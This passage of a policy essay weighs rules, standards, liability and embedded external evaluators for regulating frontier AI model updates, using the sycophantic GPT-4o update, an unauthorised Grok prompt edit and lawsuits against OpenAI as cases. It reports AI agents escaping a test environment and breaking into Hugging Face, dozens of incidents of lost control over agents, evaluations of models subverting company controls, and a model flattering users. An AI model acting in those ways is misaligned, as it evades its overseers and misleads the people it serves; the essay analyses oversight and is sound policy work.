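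American agencies may struggle to stay below that line. *Legal Considerations* points to two changes in US law that make rapid revision harder. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, as they did under the *Chevron* decision. And under the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A statute that named the agency, specified the number and let the agency change it would reduce both risks.

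A third approach is to tie the rule to an outcome. In May 2024 the California Senate passed a version of SB 1047 that covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model that "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second part would have kept up with better training methods, but it was a standard, since someone would have had to decide what a developer should have expected. It also relied on "commonly used" benchmarks, and today's common benchmarks may no longer distinguish a 2024 model from its successors. Kaplan likewise wants laboratories to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research, as well as loss. These targets would stay useful for longer than a compute figure, but developers still need tests to measure them, and those tests will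 become outdated.

Standards keep up with technical change only if someone applies them quickly. If a court takes two years to judge an update, developers will have shipped 80 more before they learn what the law required of the first. The judgment may then concern a model that nobody sells anymore and a harness that nobody uses. If precedents go out of date before there are enough of them to settle the law, the standard will keep costing $0.7m per update indefinitely, and a rule is still better even if it needs rewriting every two years.

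Courts can avoid some of this by stating their reasons in general terms. A holding that a developer should test the system it ships will outlast one about the right score on a particular test. General rules also outlast specific ones, which suggests that a lawmaker should consider each part of an update protocol separately.

### Which parts of a protocol last

The evidence on triggers supports a rough ordering:

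| Part of the protocol | How fast it dates | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and pass marks | Months to two years | Better methods and new harnesses change what a number means. |
| Content of tests | Months to two years | Models reach the top score, or gain abilities that the test never covered. |
| List of changes that count as updates | A few years | Developers find new ways to change a model's behaviour. |
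| Notice to the regulator | Slowly | A regulator needs to know what changed whatever the method. |
| Record-keeping | Slowly | Test results and configurations remain useful after the tests change. |
| Who signs off | Slowly | Someone has to be answerable for any release. |

The parts of a protocol that go out of date fastest are probably also the most expensive to write. Deciding that a named executive must approve each release takes little research, while finding out which test detects a dangerous ability may take most of the budget. So an agency can't assume that revising only the tests and thresholds will be cheap. It can still avoid reopening the whole protocol, and the records it already requires would show how past updates did on the old tests and where those tests stopped distinguishing between updates.

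Even the duties that go out of date slowly depend on how developers work. A duty to give notice before each new version suits a company that ships four versions a year. It suits Claude Code less well, because that product had three consequential changes in six weeks, including a bug that nobody could have announced in advance. A sign-off duty depends on the person signing understanding the change. Lorica plans to track in 2027 how much of model development AI does itself, and if that share keeps growing, a signature may come to mean less than it does now. These duties will eventually need amendment, but a change in training methods does not make them useless overnight, as it can with a compute threshold. A legislature can reasonably put them in a statute and leave the tests and numbers somewhere easier to change.

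## Who knows the costs and risks of an update?

Whoever sets the tests and thresholds for updates needs information that mostly only developers have. A developer can estimate what an extra round of testing would cost, and it knows how its newest model scored on internal tests and what it plans to change next month. A regulator has to guess at all this. Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards leaves out this problem.

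A developer can know more than it publishes, as Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks of its models shows. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the real speed-up exceeded two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read the private version and calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. If a law had required a review once AI doubled the speed of research, a regulator with only the public version would not have known how close the company was to that threshold.

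There are also things developers don't know. METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides remained very uncertain about it. No one knows how likely a given update is to cause a disaster, or how much a given precaution lowers the chance.

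A law can reveal what a developer knows, either through the documents it requires or through the developer's behavior, but discovering what nobody knows takes research or experience.

### Learning from what firms do

A standard lets the regulator observe firms before deciding, which might reveal their costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) works out when this is worthwhile. Its example is a regulator deciding how much capital banks must hold, but the analysis applies to any precaution that costs the firm money and benefits other people.

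Each firm chooses whether to take the precaution. The precaution is worth B to society but nothing to the firm, so no firm would take it unless required to. It costs some firms a low amount, L, and others a high amount, H, with B in between. The regulator therefore wants only the low-cost firms to take it, but it can't tell which firms those are and has to set one requirement for all.

Under a rule, the regulator sets the requirement before anyone acts, using its best estimate, p, of the chance that a firm has low costs. Requiring the precaution gains B − L from a low-cost firm and loses H − B on a high-cost one, so it pays on average only if

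p > (H − B) / (H − L).

Under a standard, the regulator announces a broad duty, and firms guess what the regulator will require. The regulator sets the requirement after seeing what they did. A firm that did too little must then take the precaution late and also pay a retrofit cost. A firm that did more than necessary may undo the work, which Kotowski and colleagues assume costs the same as a retrofit. Their regulator can only order firms to correct what they are doing. It cannot impose fines or award damages for past harm, so the analysis doesn't describe a negligence suit.

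### One developer

Suppose the precaution is an extra monitoring system for a new model version. It is worth $10m to the public and costs the developer either $4m or $16m. The formula gives (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 50%, so a rule requiring the system produces a net gain on average only if the chance of low costs is above 50%. At 75%, the average gain is $3m. At 50%, it is zero, because the $6m gain when costs are low and the $6m loss when they are high cancel out.

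If the developer is equally likely to have low or high costs, knowing which would be worth $3m to the regulator on average. The regulator would require the system when costs are low, gaining $6m, and require nothing when they are high, avoiding a loss. A standard that revealed the developer's costs would gain the same $3m, before subtracting retrofit costs.

A lone developer won't reveal whether its costs are high or low. If the regulator took holding back as a sign of high costs and responded with leniency, a low-cost developer would hold back too. If the regulator ordered a correction instead, a high-cost developer would install the system at the start to avoid the retrofit. Kotowski and colleagues prove that with one firm and two possible levels of care, the firm always begins by doing the same thing whether its costs are high or low. The information is worth $3m, but the regulator can't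 get it by waiting.

Retrofit costs can weaken the standard further. Suppose adding the system after release costs an extra $7m, because the developer has to interrupt the service and repeat its tests. Making even a low-cost developer comply would then cost $11m, for a benefit of $10m. A regulator that weighs costs against benefits will not require the system. The developer knows this, so it ships without the system, even if everyone knows its costs are low. With a 75% chance of low costs, the rule has an expected gain of $3m and the standard has none.

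At retrofit costs between $4m and $6m, though, a standard can do better than a rule. If a retrofit costs $5m, the developer installs the system at first, whether its costs are low or high, because it expects the regulator to order a retrofit otherwise. The regulator then sets a lenient requirement. A low-cost developer keeps the system, since removing it would cost $5m and save only $4m. A high-cost developer removes it, spending $5m to save $16m. If the two types are equally likely, the average gain is half of the $6m from a low-cost developer minus half of the $5m spent by a high-cost one, or $0.5m, compared with zero under the rule.

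That gain is small, and it depends on what the developer expects. The threat of a retrofit order works only if the regulator would assume that a developer who held back had low costs. If both sides expect leniency, the developer holds back and the standard yields no gain. Where the standard could lead to several outcomes, Kotowski and colleagues compare the rule with the best of them, which favors the standard.

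### Many developers

Standards work better in an industry of many small firms, because no single firm can affect the requirement by delaying precautions. A firm with low costs will tend to think that other firms also have low costs and that the regulator will therefore be strict, so it takes the precaution early. A firm with high costs expects leniency and waits. The regulator can then count how many firms acted and work out the cost of compliance across the industry.

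Keep the same costs and benefit, with a retrofit cost of $2m:

| Share of developers with low costs | What the regulator requires after watching | Average result per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nothing | −$0.2m |
| 40% | Nothing | −$0.8m |
| 60% | The monitoring system | $0.4m |
| 90% | The monitoring system | $4.6m |

The losses in the first two lines come from low-cost developers who installed the system and then paid $2m to remove it. In the last line, nine in ten developers each gain $6m for society, while the tenth loses $6m and also pays for a retrofit.

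If the regulator thinks the share is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the standard gains $2.2m per developer on average. If it thinks the share is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, the standard loses $0.2m. A rule gains nothing in either case, since the expected share is one half. So a standard is worth more when the regulator is less sure about costs, which Kotowski and colleagues prove more generally. Its advantage disappears once retrofitting costs more than $4m. Low-cost developers would then keep the system even under a lenient requirement, so the regulator would always be lenient. Knowing this, they would not install it, and the regulator would learn nothing.

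### Which case fits frontier AI?

Regulators know very little about what compliance costs AI developers, which favours an ex post standard. But only a few companies build frontier models, and each is large enough to influence what counts as reasonable. If all the leading companies release models without a certain test, a court will find it hard to say that a careful developer would have run it. The industry is closer to a single developer than to many small ones, and its companies have good reason to hide their compliance costs from regulators.

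The cost of correcting an update after release varies widely. Anthropic corrected Claude Code's system prompt within days, and OpenAI did the same with the sycophantic GPT-4o. Such corrections are cheap, so a regulator could credibly demand them later. A new version is harder to withdraw once businesses have built products on it, and a developer who publishes a model's weights can't recall them at all. The case for ex ante rules is therefore stronger for new versions and open releases than for edits to a system prompt.

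Several of the assumptions fit AI poorly, however. The most important is that the regulator knows what the precaution is worth. Kotowski and colleagues concede that this may be formidably hard to find out even for bank capital. Suppose the monitoring system might be worth $2m or $100m. At $2m no developer should install it, and at $100m all of them should, so the right choice in either case doesn't depend on their private costs. The regulator can't learn which figure is right by watching what developers spend on safety.

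The argument about holding back is also weaker when the risks are large. If the system is worth $100m, forcing a developer to retrofit it is clearly worthwhile, whether that costs $11m for a low-cost developer or $23m for a high-cost one. A developer can count on leniency only when the benefit is close to the cost, or when the regulator wrongly believes that it is. Retrofit costs are therefore a weaker reason for rules on catastrophic risks than the invented numbers suggest, provided the harm hasn't happened before the regulator acts.

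The ban on fines also matters, because a $10m charge on every version shipped without the system would immediately reveal which developers have low costs. A developer with low costs would spend $4m on the system to avoid the charge, while one with high costs would pay the charge. Kotowski and colleagues point this out, but assume that politics or administrative limits rule such charges out.

They also assume that a regulator always enforces a rule it has announced. But if a developer ignored the rule and shipped the update, a late correction would cost the same $11m as under the standard, and the regulator would have the same reason to give in. The rule therefore does little to solve the problem if the regulator can easily waive it.

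Firms can also behave strategically under rules, because they can act while the regulator is still writing them. Kotowski and colleagues, though, call rules immune to posturing on the ground that the firm acts only once the requirement is fixed. Mahoney and Sanchirico (2004), in *General and Specific Legal Rules*, observe that rule makers usually depend on the regulated firms for information about specific activities, and that the firms may use this to get rules that suit them. If an agency asked AI developers what monitoring costs, all of them would probably say $16m, whatever their actual costs.

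Firms also learn about the regulator from its enforcement. Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, argue that when a state fails to enforce a rule, firms can tell fairly clearly that it lacks the capacity. If it fails to enforce a standard, they can't be sure whether it was unable to act or found their conduct acceptable, so some keep complying. This is a point in favour of standards for a new AI agency with few staff.

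Finally, Kotowski and colleagues assume that the regulator can see whether a firm took the precaution. A regulator can check a bank's capital on its balance sheet, but an AI developer tests and monitors its models inside the company.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and much of the risk depends on how it is monitored.

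METR saw more for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI. The companies decided which of their confidential information METR could publish. METR designed the exercise to assess each company periodically, whether or not it has just released something. This suits updates because many arrive without a new model name.

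Reviewers with access to a company's reasoning can already find weaknesses in it. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small.

Anthropic's terms have since become more generous. Under an earlier arrangement with METR, Anthropic could still have vetoed an October review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, though it asked for no redactions. On October 15 the company announced that it had started giving a METR team access like an employee's. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic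 Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require certain redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so the company wants evaluators to see it and report their conclusions.

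METR's November findings show what such access can reveal. Between August 12 and October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny reports that they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A regulator relying on Anthropic's own account of that threshold would not have learned of this doubt.

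Anthropic invited in METR, a nonprofit, but readers have to take much of METR's work on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was free to say that this had happened. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, asked about the redactions in late November. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the missing information, which METR had seen, because it might help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

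OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls them good choices but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise.

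The assessors will study different things. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within it. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

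Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and it will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models. An update awaiting release is such a model, so the public could not learn of a problem from Transluce until after release. OpenAI's board-level safety committee will get the full findings, and it would be the only body outside management able to act on them before release.

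OpenAI can also request redactions from Apollo Research, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. Von Arx said employees matter because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. If someone OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet exist for such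 work, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Embedded evaluators are most useful to a regulator for checking whether a developer took a precaution and how capable its models are. None of the announced assessments covers what a safety requirement would cost the developer, so they leave Kotowski and colleagues' original problem unsolved.

Developers also keep control of the arrangement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. In September, SE Gyges objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that the company can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its willingness to question Anthropic's account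 of the warning threshold is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority. A developer with something to hide in its next update could offer a narrower assessment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay for them.

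## Does judgment after release deter harmful updates?

Embedded evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them, but a court can order the developer to hand over documents, question its staff under oath and make it pay for harm. A developer that expects this may take care over an update even if nobody has told it which tests to run. The case for liability depends on how strong that expectation is.

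In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared liability with safety regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might never be sued, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that societies broadly choose sensibly between the two.

Differences in knowledge are usually a reason to prefer liability, because it leaves the choice of precautions to the developer, who knows its own model better than an agency does. But Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also allows for a regulator that knows something the firms don't. An intelligence service, for example, may know which power grids foreign hackers are trying to enter. A developer without that information could underestimate the harm its model might do and spend too little on safeguards.

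Liability also costs less to run than regulation when accidents are rare, because a regulator has to check every update while a court deals only with those that go wrong. If one update in a thousand causes a disaster, a $100m lawsuit adds $100,000 to the average cost of an update, though developers would still pay lawyers to predict the verdict.

Liability works badly when the developer can't pay for the harm or is unlikely to face a suit.

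### A precaution that nobody buys

Suppose a new model version has a 0.1% chance of causing $50bn of harm, and a $30m monitoring system would remove the risk. The expected harm is $50m, so the system is worth buying. But the developer could pay at most $10bn before going bankrupt.

In Shavell's model, a firm chooses its level of care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y),

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q the chance that the victims sue, h the harm and y the firm's assets. Even if the victims are certain to sue, the developer expects to pay only 0.1% of $10bn, or $10m. It won't spend $30m to save $10m. The result would be the same if the possible harm were $500bn, since the developer can't lose more than it has.

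The developer would need at least $30bn in assets for the system to be worth buying. If victims sued only half the time, the system wouldn't be worth buying however large the developer's assets were, because even a developer that could pay the full $50bn would expect to pay only $25m in damages. A rule requiring the system would gain society $20m on average, minus the cost of enforcing it.

*Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan 2005) compares injurers who escape suit with injurers who can't pay. If victims sue half the time, courts can restore the incentive by doubling damages, but only if the developer has the money. Compulsory insurance could help when it doesn't. An insurer covering the full $50bn would have to charge about $50m for a version without the monitoring system and could charge almost nothing for one with it. Insurance works only if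 the insurer can check the system and estimate the risk, which is as hard for an insurer as for a regulator.

AI companies may be unable to pay damages. Character.AI, a chatbot company that faced several lawsuits over the deaths of minors, is now bankrupt (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). It also had serious revenue problems, so the lawsuits may not have caused the bankruptcy, but later victims would have to share whatever is left with its other creditors. Larger technology companies can pay much more. In 2026, Meta agreed to an $18bn settlement over children's safety (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Liability on that scale could deter most ordinary harms from an update, though it would cover barely a third of the cost of the hypothetical disaster.

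A developer is more likely to escape a lawsuit when an update does a little harm to many people. If an update cost each of 500 million users ten cents, the total would be $50m, but no user would hire a lawyer to recover ten cents. A class action or a state attorney general can combine such claims, but only if someone can show what the update did.

Even a court that makes no mistakes can leave part of the risk with the public. Under negligence law, a developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. By a formula that American lawyers often use, from the judge Learned Hand, a defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution that cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. The developer would therefore be negligent if it skipped the $30m monitoring system. If the system cost $60m, the developer could skip it, release the version and owe nothing, even if the version earned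 only $20m and exposed the public to $50m of expected harm. In *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, Weil argues that negligence law therefore allows too much risky activity. Strict liability, which makes a developer pay however careful it was, would correct this for harms the developer can afford. But with assets of $10bn, this developer would still expect to pay only $10m, less than the $20m it would earn, and would release the version.

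### Vague duties and hindsight

So far we have assumed that the developer knows what the court will decide. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) showed that uncertainty about the ruling can lead to too much care or too little. The invented figures below are for a developer that can pay for all the harm it causes, but has to pay only if a court finds it negligent. The percentages give the chance of that finding.

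| Spending on care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost, fairly predictable court | Developer's cost, unpredictable court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $60m | $60m | $60m (100%) | $36m (60%) |
| $10m | $35m | $45m | $45m (100%) | $24m (40%) |
| $20m | $20m | $40m | $30m (50%) | $27m (35%) |
| $25m | $17m | $42m | $26.7m (10%) | $30.1m (30%) |

Society does best if the developer spends $20m on care. If the court is fairly predictable, the developer spends $25m, because the last $5m cuts its chance of losing from 50% to 10%. If the court is unpredictable, the developer spends only $10m, because more care would hardly change the verdict and the developer has a good chance of escaping liability anyway.

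Johnston (1991), in *Uncertainty, Chaos, and the Torts Process*, notes that people had long known that vague tests could discourage useful activities, but economists showed only later that they could also deter too little. He adds that courts apply even clear rules with some uncertainty, and he expects the law to keep alternating between precise rules and open-ended balancing. If he is right, precedent may never give developers the settled guidance that would lower a standard's costs.

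Courts have barely begun to decide what careful testing of a model update involves, so the unpredictable column is probably closer to the truth for now, which suggests too little care. Hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable once it has happened, pushes the other way. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked some people whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding. They told others that a flood had occurred and asked whether the city had been negligent not to take the precaution. Three-quarters of the first group thought the flood too unlikely to justify the precaution, but most of the second group thought the city negligent.

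A developer that expects hindsight bias from a jury has reason to take excessive care, or to give up on careful work that won't protect it in court. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) suggests that hindsight bias may affect rules and standards differently. The bias has less effect at trial under a rule, since knowing about a disaster doesn't change whether the developer ran a required test. But hindsight also biases lawmakers, who may respond to a disaster by writing a rule against its exact cause and overlook more likely causes.

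### Using liability and rules together

Shavell's 1983 model has a role for both regulation and liability. Suppose spending $x million on care leaves a 1%/x chance of an accident, so $5m leaves a 0.2% chance and $20m leaves 0.05%. Half of all updates could do $2.5bn of harm and half could do $40bn. The developer knows which kind it has, but the regulator doesn't, so it must set one requirement for all updates. Victims sue 64% of the time, and the developer can pay the full $40bn.

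| | Care on a low-risk update | Care on a high-risk update | Average cost of care and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | $5m | $20m | $25m |
| Rule alone | $14.6m | $14.6m | $29.2m |
| Liability alone | $4m | $16m | $25.6m |
| Liability plus a $5m minimum | $5m | $16m | $25.5m |

On its own, the rule requires too much spending on low-risk updates and too little on high-risk ones. Once liability makes the developer spend more on high-risk updates, the regulator can cut the required minimum from $14.6m to $5m. Adding this minimum to liability increases the benefit by only $0.1m, so most of the benefit in this case comes from liability.

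If the developer can pay only $10bn, it spends just $8m on high-risk updates under liability, and the average cost rises to $34.1m. The best policy is then the $14.6m rule, as it would be without liability. So liability can provide much of the deterrence for harms that a developer could pay for, but for catastrophes a regulator should set the requirement without counting on lawsuits.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, also favour combining regulation with liability, but their reason is that courts are uncertain. A minimum requirement stops firms from taking too little care in the hope of a lucky verdict, and it can be lower than a regulator would choose without liability. In the table on vague courts, a $20m minimum would double the spending of the developer that faces an unpredictable court and cut society's cost from $45m to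 $40m, but it would not affect the developer that spends too much.

Adding lawsuits to regulation can also do harm. Schwartzstein and Shleifer assume that courts and regulators both make mistakes, and find that regulation is sometimes better as a replacement for litigation. It can be better when an activity is worth more to society than the harm from skimping on precautions, because a firm that fears a mistaken verdict may abandon the activity. Safe harbours are meant to reduce this fear by protecting firms that follow a set procedure.

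### What OpenAI's testers noticed

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a useful test of these ideas because OpenAI described its decision in detail. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

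The update generally did well on OpenAI's automated evaluations. Most of the safety tests that could block a launch concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which compares two versions on different groups of users, the few people who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But updates did not have to pass a test for any of these problems. OpenAI had to weigh good scores against a few people's unease, and it launched the update.

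OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

A protocol that required only the tests OpenAI was already running would have approved the update. An outside regulator would probably not have thought to add a sycophancy test, although someone with access to OpenAI's internal discussions might have. A procedural rule, such as one requiring OpenAI to investigate any expert tester's concern before launch, would have had a better chance of catching the problem. That requirement would not have had to name sycophancy, but it would have delayed other updates over concerns that proved unfounded.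 OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers feel that a model is slightly off, so outsiders can't tell how much delay it would cause.

The same gap would make it hard for a court to judge the decision. OpenAI has since called the launch "the wrong call" and said that the testers were hinting at something important. A jury that knew how the update turned out would probably agree. But to decide whether OpenAI was careless, the jury would need to know how the warning looked before the launch, among all the others that led nowhere. Delaying a change in personality for a week to investigate would have been a small burden on OpenAI, though, which would help a plaintiff under Hand's formula.

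Harm would be harder to prove. The update was live for less than a week, and a plaintiff would have to show that this version caused the injury, rather than an earlier version or something else in the person's life. A regulator enforcing a testing rule would not need to prove that the update caused any harm.

Afterwards OpenAI changed its process in ways that combine rules and standards. It said it would add sycophancy tests, a specific fix for a known problem. It also promised to block launches over behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good, which leaves the decision to judgment. It planned an optional early-testing phase for some updates and said it would announce even subtle changes, as it had not announced this one in advance.

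Users' complaints and the company's own monitoring prompted all of this within about a week of the release, long before any court could have ordered it. The threat of liability may have encouraged OpenAI to act fast, but the timing can't show whether it did. Liability might also make such public accounts rarer, since a company's lawyers may prefer that it not admit mistakes. American evidence law generally stops plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, but that protection may not cover a published admission.

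### When someone changes Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt early that morning. The company said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke its internal policies (quoted in IT-Online).

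xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made the edit got around it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company had given a similar explanation in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. After the May incident it promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team watch for bad answers around the clock. Publication didn't prevent another failure. In July xAI changed Grok's prompt again, and reversed the change after the chatbot gave racist responses.

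OpenAI followed its procedure, which had a gap. xAI said someone evaded its procedure in May. A more detailed list of tests would not have helped if the person making the change could skip them all. A software-enforced rule requiring a second person to approve every prompt before it went live might have worked. A court or regulator could also apply such a rule easily, because it would need only the log of changes.

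Liability would do little to deter incidents like Grok's, even if the breach were clear, because few people could show that a chatbot's political remark had caused them any loss. The pressure on xAI came from publicity, and the repeated incidents suggest that publicity wasn't enough to deter them.

### What the courts have been asked to decide

The lawsuits over GPT-4o mostly concern the model as a whole rather than the April update. On November 6, 2025, two advocacy groups filed seven suits in California state courts on behalf of teenagers and adults. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reports claims including wrongful death, negligence and defective design. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic.

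*The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Character.AI had settled claims against it and courts had refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. Section 230 is the US law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Losing that defence makes it easier to sue an AI developer, but neither the loss nor a settlement establishes that a developer was careless, and a settlement sets no precedent.

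Florida sued OpenAI in June, and in September a federal judge returned the case to state court (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On October 14 eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states share lawyers, and their complaints share long identical passages, but they filed separately, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims (Bernard and Hendrix 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). California has combined many of the private suits into one proceeding, which should avoid some of this duplication.

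The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also say that it rushed from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and they cite sycophancy as evidence that it set out to keep users engaged. A court could find that OpenAI misled consumers and still not decide how much testing an update needs. Developers might respond to such a verdict by promising less and leaving their testing as it is.

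California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. Most of what the public knows about the case comes from allegations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27. If that is true, the investigation uncovered incidents that OpenAI had not disclosed voluntarily. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". A court will have to consider whether it was foreseeable before it happened.

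*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a spokesperson's reply that the suit singles OpenAI out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Evidence that competitors had the same problem might help OpenAI show that it met the industry's usual level of care, but it could also show that OpenAI had plenty of warning.

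Foreseeability is also at issue in a private suit over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. The plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

| Dispute | Main allegation | What OpenAI has acknowledged | Reported ruling by early December 2026 |
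|---|---|---|---|
| Private suits over GPT-4o | It released the model early despite internal warnings. | The April 2025 update was sycophantic, and launching it was a mistake. | None on whether OpenAI was at fault |
| Florida | It misled consumers and endangered children. | No fault | The case belongs in state court. |
| Eight other states | It made false claims of safety and misused children's data. | No fault | None |
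| California | It tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public. | Its models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. | None |

The Hugging Face case also shows a limit of any law that applies only once a model is released. In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, a coalition of states says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July. OpenAI says the models were still undergoing a security evaluation. Bonta avoids the problem by relying on broad laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, which cover testing as well as products.

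How much those laws deter depends on how a court applies them. Bonta wants a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be $400,000, a trivial amount for any leading AI company. If a court instead counted a violation for each of a million people misled about safety, the total would be $5bn. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost more than the penalties.

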